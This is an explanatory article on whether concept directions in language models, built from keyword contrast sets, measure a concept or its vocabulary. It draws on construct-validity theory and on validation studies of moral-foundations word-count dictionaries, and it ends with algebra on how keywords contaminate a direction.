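# Do concept directions built from keyword contrasts measure the concept or its vocabulary?

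## Concept directions, contrast sets and construct validity

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a concept, such as truthfulness, sentiment or fairness. To find one, they run two groups of texts through the model, one that expresses the concept and one that does not, and compare the model's internal states on the two groups to find what separates them. The two groups form a contrast set. Researchers then use the direction to score new texts for the concept, or add it to the model's internal states to push the output towards the concept.

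Many contrast sets depend on keywords, which are words closely associated with the concept that appear on only one side. If "betrayed" and "unfair" appear throughout the moral side and never on the neutral side, the direction may represent a moral concept or the vocabulary people use for it. Social scientists had the same problem when they measured psychological attributes by counting words. Psychologists in the 1950s had already developed ways to think about it when they asked what it takes to show that a test measures the attribute it is named after.

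### Hidden states and layers

A language model splits a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, and both add their outputs to the vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a token's hidden state after a given layer as the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model studied in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), has 16 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 2,048 numbers.

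A direction might capture more than vocabulary because hidden states depend on context. Older static embeddings gave a word the same vector in every sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example "Not too bad actually", where a fixed vector for "bad" indicates the wrong sentiment. A hidden state can reflect the "not". But the token's own embedding is one of the terms added together to form the hidden state, so information about the word is present from the start.

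Work on concept directions also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode many concepts as directions, with positions further along a direction representing more of the concept. Braun reviews evidence for it for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. Braun's own tests on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality suggest that a straight line approximates some behaviours poorly.

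Building a concept direction requires one vector per text, but a model produces a hidden state for every token. Sadeghi and Becker use the hidden state of the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all tokens. Below, $h(x)$ is the vector that represents text $x$ at a chosen layer.

### From a contrast set to a direction

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, built a contrast set of 240 minimal pairs, that is, pairs of texts identical except for one small edit. One of them sets "She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman". Call the moral sentences $P$ and the neutral ones $N$. The simplest direction is the difference in means, the average hidden state of one side minus that of the other:

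$$w_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

With a single pair, this is $h(\text{She betrayed the woman}) - h(\text{She greeted the woman})$. OLMo-2 processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "She" is the same in both sentences and cancels. The remaining difference comes from the verb and from "the" and "woman", whose hidden states contain information about the verb. It mixes everything that distinguishes betraying from greeting: betraying is wrong, it is unpleasant, it presupposes trust, and the words themselves are different.

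Averaging over many pairs shrinks the differences that vary from pair to pair and keeps those the pairs share. The builder hopes that the concept is the only consistent difference. But *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sides often also differ in length, syntax, shared words or answer format, and that the direction may then encode those differences instead.

The other common method trains a linear probe, a classifier that guesses from the hidden state which side a text belongs to. It computes a probability

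$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a text on the concept side and 0 for the rest. Confident mistakes cost most. After training, the builder divides $w$ by its length and uses it as the direction. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson did this for six moral categories at each of 16 layers. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training texts. With so few texts in so many dimensions, a probe can nearly always separate its training data, so only accuracy on texts outside the training set means anything.

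The two methods can give different directions from the same texts. Suppose one side's average is 2 units higher than the other's on each of two coordinates. Within each side, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4. The difference in means is (2, 2). A Fisher discriminant, the closed-form classifier that Sadeghi and Becker use in place of a trained probe, here divides each difference by the coordinate's variance. This gives (2, 0.5), with less weight on the noisier coordinate because it is less useful for telling the sides apart.

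*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two other recipes. One subtracts a single pair of prompts, and the other takes the first principal component of many pair differences, which is the axis along which those differences vary most. All the recipes start from a contrast, and the only information about the concept comes from the builder's decision about which texts go on which side.

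### Scoring and steering

To score a text, one takes the dot product of its hidden state with the direction:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

When $w$ has length 1, this is the projection of the hidden state onto the direction, or how far the text lies along it. If the direction works on the running example, "She betrayed the woman" scores higher than "She greeted the woman". The builder hopes that any other sentence about a wrong will also score higher than a neutral one.

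Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Hidden states have larger norms in later layers, so the same $\alpha$ can have a strong effect in one layer and a weak effect in another. *From Stories to Features* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying a unit-length direction by the average norm of the hidden states at that layer, and tries strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. A builder steering with the moral direction would give the model a neutral prompt and look for more talk of wrongdoing in the continuation.

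A direction that detects a concept well may not steer a model well. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores above a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Difference in means scored 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940. On steering, which they graded from 0 to 2, difference in means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three other models, and the best detector was not the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. As they point out, a direction can predict a concept through some other property that varies with it, so good detection does not establish what the direction represents.

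### Word-count dictionaries

Long before anyone computed directions, researchers scored texts with word-count dictionaries. A dictionary is a list of words chosen to reflect a construct, and the score is the share of a text's words that appear on the list:

$$D(x) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of words in } x \text{ that are on the list}}{\text{total number of words in } x}$$

The best-known program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which comes with more than 100 such lists. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0 for positive emotion. A list for disloyalty might contain "betrayed", "traitor" and "deserted". "She betrayed the woman" would then score 25, because one of its four words matches, while "She sold the woman's secrets to her rivals" would score 0, though it describes a betrayal in more detail. LIWC also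 produces false matches, such as counting "mad" as an anger word in "he's mad for her". The developers expect such mistakes to average out in long texts and advise some scepticism about texts of fewer than 25 to 50 words.

A dictionary score is also a kind of projection, with word frequencies in place of the hidden state and a weight of 1 for every word on the list. A reader can see which words the score counts, but can't tell from a concept direction's 2,048 numbers how much of it reflects the word "betrayed".

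### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety proneness, for example, cannot be observed directly, and no single observation settles how much of it a person has. The definition needs little change to apply to texts and directions. The construct is the attribute the builder wants the measure to capture, such as concern for loyalty, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute.

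Their main example is an imaginary test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating. It doesn't establish that X measures anxiety proneness, because X might instead measure academic aspiration, and ambitious students would also sweat at that news. The two interpretations predict different correlations with other measures, so further evidence can decide between them. Suppose X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because they make the aspiration interpretation implausible.

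Cronbach and Meehl treat the outcome as a matter of degree. If a test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance (.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. The test may still be useful, and its user now has some idea of how large the contamination is.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is separation between measures of different constructs. Both are necessary because every test combines some content with some procedure, and scores can agree because of the procedure alone. In data that Kelley and Krey collected from schoolchildren in 1934, classmates' ratings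 of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on how children rate each other than on courtesy.

Too much agreement with tests of other traits can also invalidate a test. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence whose subtests correlated .23 to .31 with one another, and .29 to .40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different format, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was separate from mental alertness. Concept directions for loyalty and fairness may similarly resemble each other because the same procedure, a one-word swap, produced both.

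### What accuracy on the builder's labels can show

The usual evidence for a concept direction is that it correctly classifies held-out texts from its own contrast set. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, this is a difference between groups. They cite a scale of attitude towards the church, which its makers checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. The lack of a difference would have counted heavily against the scale, but a difference was only a start because attendance is not the same as attitude. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between scores and groups, and they would suspect an intelligence-test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren.

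Builders of contrast sets write clear cases on purpose, so high accuracy does not count against a direction. It is only weak evidence in the direction's favour, though, because the held-out sentences are constructed in the same way as the training sentences. Any property that separates the two sides in training will also separate them in the test, whether or not it is the property the builder meant to capture.

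The two sides of each of Reblitz-Richardson's 240 pairs differ in one morally loaded word, which a probe can pick up from statistics about single tokens. Probes on OLMo-2 1B reached about 95 per cent accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, within the first 4,000 steps of the model's training. Reblitz-Richardson reads this early success as a sign of how quickly moral vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary, and does not conclude that the model had learned morality by then. Outside the moral domain, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts rather than hidden states. It reached an AUROC of 0.914, against 0.942 for difference in means, even though the test data included texts that used a concept's words in a different sense.

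*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes test prompts written to a "construct-validity standard" that required each prompt to give a behaviour the chance to appear without naming it.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Most of the experiments on moral directions take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed to describe the moral concerns that cultures share, not to determine what is right. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) measured five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Across four studies, liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Some versions of the theory add liberty. The theory classes care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and loyalty,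 authority and sanctity as binding people into groups.

The appeal of moral foundations theory for people who build concept directions is largely practical. It gives them a short list of named constructs and predictions about which should lie close together. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 1,200 candidate pairs from hand-written examples, then took 40 of them for each of six foundations. Reblitz-Richardson used the theory to balance the dataset and does not claim that language models organise morality this way.

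Under that scheme, "She betrayed the woman" belongs to loyalty. A direction built from the pair containing it and 39 similar pairs might track loyalty, but it might equally track wrongdoing of any kind, unpleasantness, or the presence of words like "betrayed". All four properties would give much the same scores on those 40 pairs, so the fact that the direction separates the two sides doesn't show which property it tracks.

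## What validation studies found about word-count dictionaries

Word-count dictionaries may also measure a concept's vocabulary rather than the concept itself. Social scientists have tried to find out by comparing dictionary scores with evidence that does not depend on the word list, such as human readers' judgements or questionnaire answers. Scores from moral dictionaries, which are the dictionaries most similar to moral concept directions, have mostly matched this evidence poorly.

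### The Moral Foundations Dictionary and its successors

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek compiled the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) for *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. They wrote down typical words for each foundation, added synonyms, related terms and antonyms, and removed words that didn't seem to belong. This left 295 words and word stems. A stem matches every word that begins with it, so "tradition*" counts "traditions" and "traditional". Each foundation has a list of virtue words, such as "justice" for fairness, and a list of vice words, such as "segregate" for fairness.

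Graham and his co-authors used the MFD to compare sermons from liberal and conservative churches in the United States. They then asked people who did not know where a sermon came from to rate the passages that contained dictionary words. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that these ratings supported the prediction that liberal sermons would focus more on care and fairness, and conservative ones more on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Because the raters saw only passages with matches, they could catch a word used in the wrong sense but not a passage about loyalty that contained no loyalty words.

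The developers of the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) tested it on sermons because preachers discuss moral values openly. They also tried it on speeches from Republican and Democratic conventions, where it failed to pick out distinctive moral content. According to Rehbein and colleagues, most later users ignored this warning and treated the MFD as validated for any kind of text.

The MFD2.0, from 2019, is one of two successors meant to fix the list. It has 2,103 entries, and its developers found the extra words with the help of word embeddings, vectors that place words of similar meaning near each other. Each virtue or vice list grew from about 32 words to about 204, but a word still counts fully or not at all.

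The extended dictionary, or eMFD, from 2021, replaced the experts' choices with those of ordinary readers. Its developers asked 557 crowd workers to read US news articles. For each article, a worker received one foundation at random and highlighted the passages that expressed it. The weight of a word $w$ for a foundation $f$ is the proportion of its appearances that readers highlighted:

$$p_f(w) = \frac{\text{times } w \text{ fell inside a highlight for } f}{\text{times readers assigned to } f \text{ saw } w}$$

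If readers assigned to highlight passages about care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for care is 0.8. The finished dictionary gives each of its 3,270 words five such weights, along with the average sentiment of the passages in which the word appeared. "Kill" can therefore count for more than a word with a weaker link to care. But readers highlighted whole passages, so an ordinary word that often appears near moral ones also acquires a weight. The developers also used only articles with at least one word from the original MFD, so moral passages that used entirely different words were less likely to be included.

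### Agreement with human readers

Rehbein and colleagues compared these three dictionaries, and a fourth made for political texts, with human readings of German party manifestos. They used what six parties wrote about migration, culture and the media for the 2021 federal election, which gave 18 texts averaging about 1,000 words.

Two trained linguistics students marked every value, goal or action that a party presented as right or wrong. One found 1,084 of these moral frames and the other 1,144. Four coders then decided which moral foundations each frame belonged to, and Rehbein and colleagues kept a label if at least three of the four had chosen it. Fewer than half of the two students' frames had exactly the same boundaries, though 75 to 80 per cent overlapped. These differences had little effect once Rehbein and colleagues turned the frames into a score for each text. The two students'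 scores correlated between .79 and .98, depending on the foundation.

No dictionary correlated significantly with the human scores on all four foundations that the coders found in the manifestos. The political dictionary came closest. Its English version, applied to machine translations of the manifestos, correlated significantly for care, fairness and loyalty but not authority. Its German version, applied to the original text, correlated significantly for only two foundations, and both correlations were weak.

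The coders found no appeals to sanctity, but the dictionaries gave some texts sanctity scores. The culture manifestos of the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats scored highest because they contained the words "sickness", "preserve" and "exploited", which are on the MFD's sanctity lists. The parties used these words when discussing matters such as sick pay for artists.

With only 18 texts, a correlation has to reach about .47 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a non-significant correlation can still reflect moderate agreement. The human benchmark is also slightly inflated because the same four coders supplied the foundation labels for both students' frames. The high correlations therefore mostly reflect agreement about where the frames were.

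The results for individual frames are harder to explain away. Rehbein and colleagues list three typical fairness demands from the Left party, including "barrier-free accessibility" and an objection to "persecution due to sexual orientation". None of them raised any dictionary's fairness score. For authority, the coders scored the far-right AfD highest, as the theory would predict, but the MFD gave high scores to the Greens. The Greens' manifesto contained "legal", "authorities" and "position", with "legal" appearing in sentences such as "Non-profit journalism needs legal certainty".

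### When the choice of dictionary changes the result

Two dictionaries for the same construct should at least agree with each other, a minimal form of what Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. On the German manifestos, the MFD and MFD2.0 correlated significantly for fairness and loyalty but not for care, authority or sanctity, even though the MFD2.0 is an enlarged version of the MFD. The eMFD's developers compared it with the MFD2.0 on 1,985 news articles that they had held out when building it. Correlations between matching lists ranged from .16 for loyalty vices to .62 for care vices. Each list correlated more strongly with its namesake in the other dictionary than with any of that dictionary's other lists, but the two loyalty-vice scores shared less than 3 per cent of their variance.

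The choice of dictionary can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. In 2020, Jeremy Frimer, who led the work on the MFD2.0, tried to replicate the finding about liberal and conservative moral language across several studies. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, report that he found only partial support, and they take this instability as a reason to doubt the MFD's validity. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, report that the link between ideology and moral language depended on which dictionary Frimer used for his political texts, which included State of the Union addresses, speeches in Congress and party platforms.

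Wang and Inbar found the wider literature on politicians just as inconsistent. In four months of tweets from 2014, more liberal members of Congress used more words from every foundation except authority. In newspaper opinion pieces about stem-cell research, only opponents of the research used sanctity words. Wang and Inbar suggest that word counting is partly responsible. Most words in the moral dictionaries are rare, so including or dropping a few can change the results substantially. But they point out that these studies covered different issues and years, so real differences in rhetoric could explain some of the disagreement.

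Even with a fixed word list, scores depend on what the word count is divided by. Rehbein and colleagues scored the manifestos in two common ways, dividing the number of loyalty words either by the length of the text or by the number of moral words in it. If two 1,000-word texts each have 10 loyalty words, both score 1 per cent by the first method. But if one has 10 other moral words and the other has 40, they score 50 per cent and 20 per cent by the second. Researchers seldom explain which method they chose or why. On the manifestos, the second method removed nearly all the significant correlations, both among the dictionaries and between the dictionaries and the coders.

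### Moral words and people's moral concerns

Many researchers treat moral language as a sign of what the writer cares about. Kennedy and colleagues tested that assumption on 2,691 people who had answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a 30-item survey about moral concerns, and shared their Facebook posts. The sample contained 107,798 posts, with about 1,158 words per person.

For each foundation, Kennedy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a person's questionnaire score from their language, and tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it. The regression could use all of a dictionary's categories at once and weight them freely, which gives the dictionary a better chance of predicting the score than ordinary use does. They also tested measures that were not specific to morality, including the full set of LIWC categories, which range from pronouns to emotion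 words, and the average of hidden states from BERT, an early language model. The table gives the percentage of variance in questionnaire scores that each measure explained.

| Measure of language | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD, word counts | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| MFD2.0, word counts | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| MFD, embedding similarity | 4.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
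| LIWC, all categories | 4.0 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| BERT hidden states | 8.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.9 |

The Moral Foundations Dictionary predicted sanctity scores best, but even there it explained only 2.2 per cent of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about .15 between predicted and actual scores. It explained almost none of the variance in fairness scores. How often someone writes "justice" or "unfair" on Facebook is therefore a very poor guide to how much they say they care about fairness.

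Part of the weakness comes from the questionnaire. Its fairness items had an internal consistency of .64, against .87 for sanctity, so the fairness scores contained more noise that no measure of language could predict. It also measures considered opinions about general principles, while Moral Foundations Theory is about quick intuitions. But these faults affect every row of the table equally, and the general measures still did better than the MFD's word counts on every foundation.

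BERT's higher figures do not make it a valid measure of moral concern, because a regression can use anything in a person's posts that correlates with the questionnaire score. If religious people care more about sanctity, for example, mentions of church services will predict sanctity scores, even though attending church is not the same as caring about sanctity.

A related analysis of 2,688 Facebook users suggests that using more moral words can go with less moral concern. In *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (2020), Kennedy and several of the same co-authors found that people who used more virtue words reported more concern for care and sanctity, but people who used more vice words reported less concern for authority.

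### A placebo test of moral contagion

Researchers also commonly defend a dictionary by showing that its scores predict something they ought to predict. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues used word lists to count "moral-emotional" words in tweets about same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with roughly 20 per cent more retweets. They called this moral contagion, and it became an influential account of how outrage spreads online.

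In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the result on the original data, then applied the same word lists and the same kind of regression to six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted wider sharing in two of the six, those about COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation. In the #MeToo collection, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 9 per cent less sharing. The other three collections showed no significant effect.

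For comparison, Burton and colleagues counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, a measure with no plausible meaning. This "XYZ contagion" predicted wider sharing in four of the six collections. In the #MeToo tweets, each extra X, Y or Z went with 13 per cent more sharing. When each count was used as the only predictor, the letter count fitted the data better than the count of moral-emotional words in five of the six collections.

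Longer tweets contain more letters of every kind, so length may be part of the explanation. A researcher could control for length, but tweets differ in many other ways, and published studies disagree about what to control for. Burton and colleagues therefore reran the analysis on their three largest collections with up to 40 combinations of controls and rules for removing extremely popular tweets. The median effect of the letters was positive in all three, while that of moral-emotional words was positive in two and slightly negative in the #MeToo tweets. Epidemiologists had the same problem earlier, when standard regressions on a large health survey made acne, headaches and height look contagious.

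Burton and colleagues say that moral emotion may well affect sharing, and that laboratory work seems to support this. Their placebo result does not rule out such an effect, but concerns the inference from a correlation to an explanation. In a large and messy dataset, a meaningless count can also predict the outcome, so a successful prediction is little evidence that a dictionary measures the construct it is named after.

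Brady, Rathje and colleagues have since carried out a preregistered replication with a sample of 849,266, reported in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion*. A replication of that size can show how reliably the words are associated with sharing, but testing whether they measure moral emotion requires a comparison with human judgement.

Burton and colleagues used the 2017 word lists to predict which tweets human annotators had judged to express something moral. The AUROC was 0.832 on #MeToo tweets but 0.517, barely above chance, on a collection of hate speech. Someone who validated the lists only on #MeToo tweets would have had good evidence that they worked, but would not have learned that they fail on hate speech.

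### How word counts go wrong

Some errors arise because a word has several senses. "Her face betrayed no surprise" scores 20 on a disloyalty list that contains "betrayed", because one of its five words matches, but the sentence doesn't describe disloyalty. Similarly, the MFD counted the "legal" in "legal certainty" as respect for authority. Stems can also match unrelated words, as in Wang and Inbar's example of "happ*", which is meant to catch "happy" and "happiness" but also catches "happened". Adding words to a list finds more of the relevant texts but also produces more of these false matches.

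Negation and quotation cause a different kind of error. The word has its usual sense, but the writer is denying it or reporting someone else's view. "She never betrayed the woman" also scores 20, although it describes loyalty. Rehbein and colleagues give an example from a Christian Democrat's speech in parliament: "A year ago, the Greens were already calling for 'fair digital markets'". The speaker is reporting a rival party's demand, but "fair" is still counted as a sign of the speaker's own concern for fairness.

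Whether such a match is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Both sentences mention the concept, so the speech should count in a study of how often parliament discusses fairness, but not in a study of which parties value it. Dictionary studies often count mentions and then treat them as evidence of what the speaker values. Rehbein and colleagues note that most earlier work took every moral word in a document as an expression of its author's values.

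A dictionary also misses every text that expresses the concept in words it doesn't list, as with the woman whose secrets were sold to her rivals. This seems to be the largest problem in the German manifestos. Only about 20 per cent of the moral frames named an abstract value such as freedom or justice. Most of the rest described something to be done or prevented, usually in plain language. The coders labelled "preserving Germany's cultural identity" as an appeal to loyalty, but none of the dictionaries counted any of its words towards loyalty. Sometimes an accidental match hides a miss. "Fighting the causes of flight" raised the score for care only because "fighting" is on the list of harm words.

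Errors are hardest to notice when they come from words that vary with a text's topic or genre. In a manifesto about working conditions in the arts, a sentence such as "Artists should receive full pay during sickness" gets a higher sanctity score because it contains "sickness". Other manifestos on the subject are likely to contain the word too, so the dictionary partly measures how much a party writes about employment.

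This can look like success in a validation study. On news articles, the eMFD's care scores correlated .36 with a separate program's tagging of articles about killing, and its developers cited this as evidence of construct validity. Articles about killing usually do involve harm, but a list of words about violent death would produce the same correlation even if it were unrelated to whether the writer expressed moral concern. To tell whether the scores track moral concern or just vocabulary, a study would need articles about killing that make no moral point, such as a dry report on homicide statistics, and articles that express concern for victims of something else.

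### What averaging can and cannot repair

The usual defence of word counts is that mistakes cancel out over many texts. It is correct for some of the errors above. Suppose a text's score depends on the construct $C$, on its topic $T$ and on random stray matches $\varepsilon$:

$$D = \lambda C + \gamma T + \varepsilon$$

The difference between the average scores of two groups of texts is then

$$\bar D_1 - \bar D_2 = \lambda(\bar C_1 - \bar C_2) + \gamma(\bar T_1 - \bar T_2) + (\bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_2)$$

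The last term shrinks as the groups grow, but the topic term stays the same. If stray matches have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each group has $n$ texts, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

Suppose two parties care equally about authority, but one writes more about legislation and scores 0.3 points higher on average because the dictionary counts "legal" and "authorities". Let $\sigma$, the standard deviation of scores within each party, be 2. With 100 texts from each party, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so the 0.3-point difference is only about one standard error from zero. With 10,000 texts from each, the standard error is 0.028, and the same difference is more than ten standard errors from zero. The larger sample would show a highly significant difference in authority scores that came entirely from the subject matter.

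Averaging therefore works best when the groups write about the same things in the same genre, so that $\bar T_1$ and $\bar T_2$ are close. The sermons came closer to this than most material, since they shared a genre and preachers tend to name the values they are talking about. In the held-out news articles, the MFD, the MFD2.0 and the eMFD gave broadly similar results for partisan outlets, with more loyalty and authority words in Breitbart and more care and fairness words in The Huffington Post. This agreement makes it unlikely that a few odd words produced the pattern, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern reflects the stories each outlet chose to cover.

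### What better lists improved, and what a count of moral words is good for

The newer dictionaries improve on the original. On the held-out news articles, the eMFD explained 2.9 per cent of the variance in how often people shared an article on Facebook, against 0.8 per cent for the MFD and 0.7 per cent for the MFD2.0. The gain is small, and predicting shares is weak evidence of validity given Burton and colleagues' placebo. The political dictionary's relative success on the German manifestos is better evidence for careful list-making. Its developers had adapted it to the kind of text it would score, and its English version agreed with human readers on three of four foundations.

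Embeddings brought a larger improvement. Wang and Inbar averaged the vectors of a few words for each list, such as "betray", "treason", "disloyal" and "traitor", and measured how similar each text's average vector was to the result. This method recovers some of what a plain count misses, because a text can score highly without containing any of those words. On a sample of their tweets, it reached an average F1 score of .865 against human ratings. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correct with the share of texts that should be flagged that the method finds, and its maximum is 1. In Kennedy and colleagues' data, the same technique raised the variance that the MFD explained from 1.0 to 4.8 per cent for care and from 1.6 to 7.2 per cent for authority. For fairness, however, it left the MFD at 0.9 per cent and made the MFD2.0 slightly worse than guessing the average.

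Dictionaries also have practical advantages that a validity coefficient doesn't measure. *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag* (2023) explains that political scientists turned to them because a word list can cover every manifesto, while researchers who code statements by hand can read only a sample. One of the first populism dictionaries was used to score the manifestos of 24 parties in four countries. Its developers started from a written definition of populism as a combination of people-centrism and anti-elitism, so a critic could compare the words with the definition. Mistakes are also easy to trace. Rehbein and colleagues could explain the Greens' odd authority score by looking up which words had matched.

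Some research questions are about vocabulary itself. Voters respond strongly to moral language from politicians, whatever the politicians privately believe, so it is useful to know when politicians use it. Wang and Inbar studied 687,360 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to early 2018. Both parties used more moral language after Donald Trump won the presidency, and the increase was larger among Democrats for nearly every category. In 2.6 million speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2017, both parties used more of most kinds of moral language when they were in the minority. Parties probably use moral language to rally supporters and need it more when they are out of power. This explains the pattern better than the idea that politicians' moral concerns change whenever control of a chamber does.

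Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) treat moralizing as a speech act, something people do with words, in *The Moralization Corpus*, which contains annotated examples from several genres. When a speaker invokes "justice" as though it needed no further argument, the choice of word is part of how they argue. Researchers studying moralizing in this way don't have to show that a score for moral vocabulary measures private conviction, but they still have to exclude non-moral uses of words, such as "legal" in "legal certainty".

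## What the dictionary findings imply for directions built from keywords

Word-count dictionaries depend on vocabulary because they count only words. Concept directions come from hidden states, which also reflect context, so it isn't obvious that they share this problem. Simple algebra shows how a direction can measure the keyword, and experiments on language models suggest roughly how often this is likely to happen.

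### The keyword's share of the direction

Suppose the hidden state of a text is a sum of four parts:

$$h(x) = b + C(x)\,u + K(x)\,w + \varepsilon(x)$$

The baseline $b$ is the same for every text. $C(x)$ is 1 if the text expresses the concept and 0 otherwise, and $K(x)$ is 1 if the text contains the keyword and 0 otherwise. The vector $u$ is what the concept adds to the hidden state, $w$ is what the keyword adds, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is everything else about the text.

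Let $p$ be the share of positive texts that contain the keyword and $q$ the share of negative texts that do. The positive texts average $b + u + pw$ plus their average noise, and the negative texts average $b + qw$ plus theirs. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in means, written $d$ here because $w$ now stands for the keyword:

$$d = u + (p-q)\,w + (\bar\varepsilon_P - \bar\varepsilon_N)$$

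The keyword contributes to the direction in proportion to the difference in its frequency between the two sides, so even a very common keyword cancels if it is equally common on both.

For a worked example, let $u$ and $w$ be at right angles, with $u$ of length 1 and $w$ of length 2. Ignoring noise, the cosine between the direction and the concept is

$$\cos(d,u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4(p-q)^2}}$$

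If every positive text contains the keyword and no negative text does, $p-q = 1$. The direction's cosine is then 0.45 with the concept and 0.89 with the keyword, so it lies much closer to the keyword. If the keyword appears in 60 per cent of positive texts and 40 per cent of negative ones, $p-q = 0.2$ and the cosine with the concept is 0.93.

Even when a direction's cosine with the concept is 0.93, the keyword can strongly affect its scores. When the direction scores a text, the concept adds $u \cdot d = 1$ and the keyword adds $w \cdot d = 4(p-q)$. At $p-q = 0.2$, the keyword adds 0.8, almost as much as the concept. At $p-q = 1$ it adds 4, so "She never betrayed the woman" scores 4 points above the baseline, while "She sold the woman's secrets to her rivals" scores only 1 point above it.

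Testing on held-out texts from the same contrast set would not reveal any of this. "She betrayed the woman" scores 5 and "She greeted the woman" scores 0, so the direction separates them. It would also separate them if the model had no representation of disloyalty, because with $u = 0$ the scores would be 4 and 0.

Contrast sets with $p-q = 1$ are common. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes sets of 100 pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The subject changes from pair to pair, so information about chefs and teachers averages out, but every sentence on one side ends with "happy" and every sentence on the other ends with "sad".

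Using a different keyword in each pair helps up to a point. With 40 unrelated keywords, each with a part of length 2 at right angles to all the others, the average keyword part has length $2/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.32, and the cosine with the concept rises to 0.95. But "betrayed", "cheated" and "deserted" are related, since they are all unpleasant and tend to appear in similar kinds of writing. Averaging leaves whatever the keywords have in common at full strength, whether that is disloyalty or just unpleasantness.

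### What more texts and a trained probe can correct

Adding texts shrinks the noise term and leaves $(p-q)w$ unchanged. In the table, each text has independent noise with a typical length of 4, four times the length of the concept part. The entries are approximate cosines between the direction and the concept.

| Keyword imbalance, $p-q$ | 40 texts per side | 4,000 texts per side | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
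| 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

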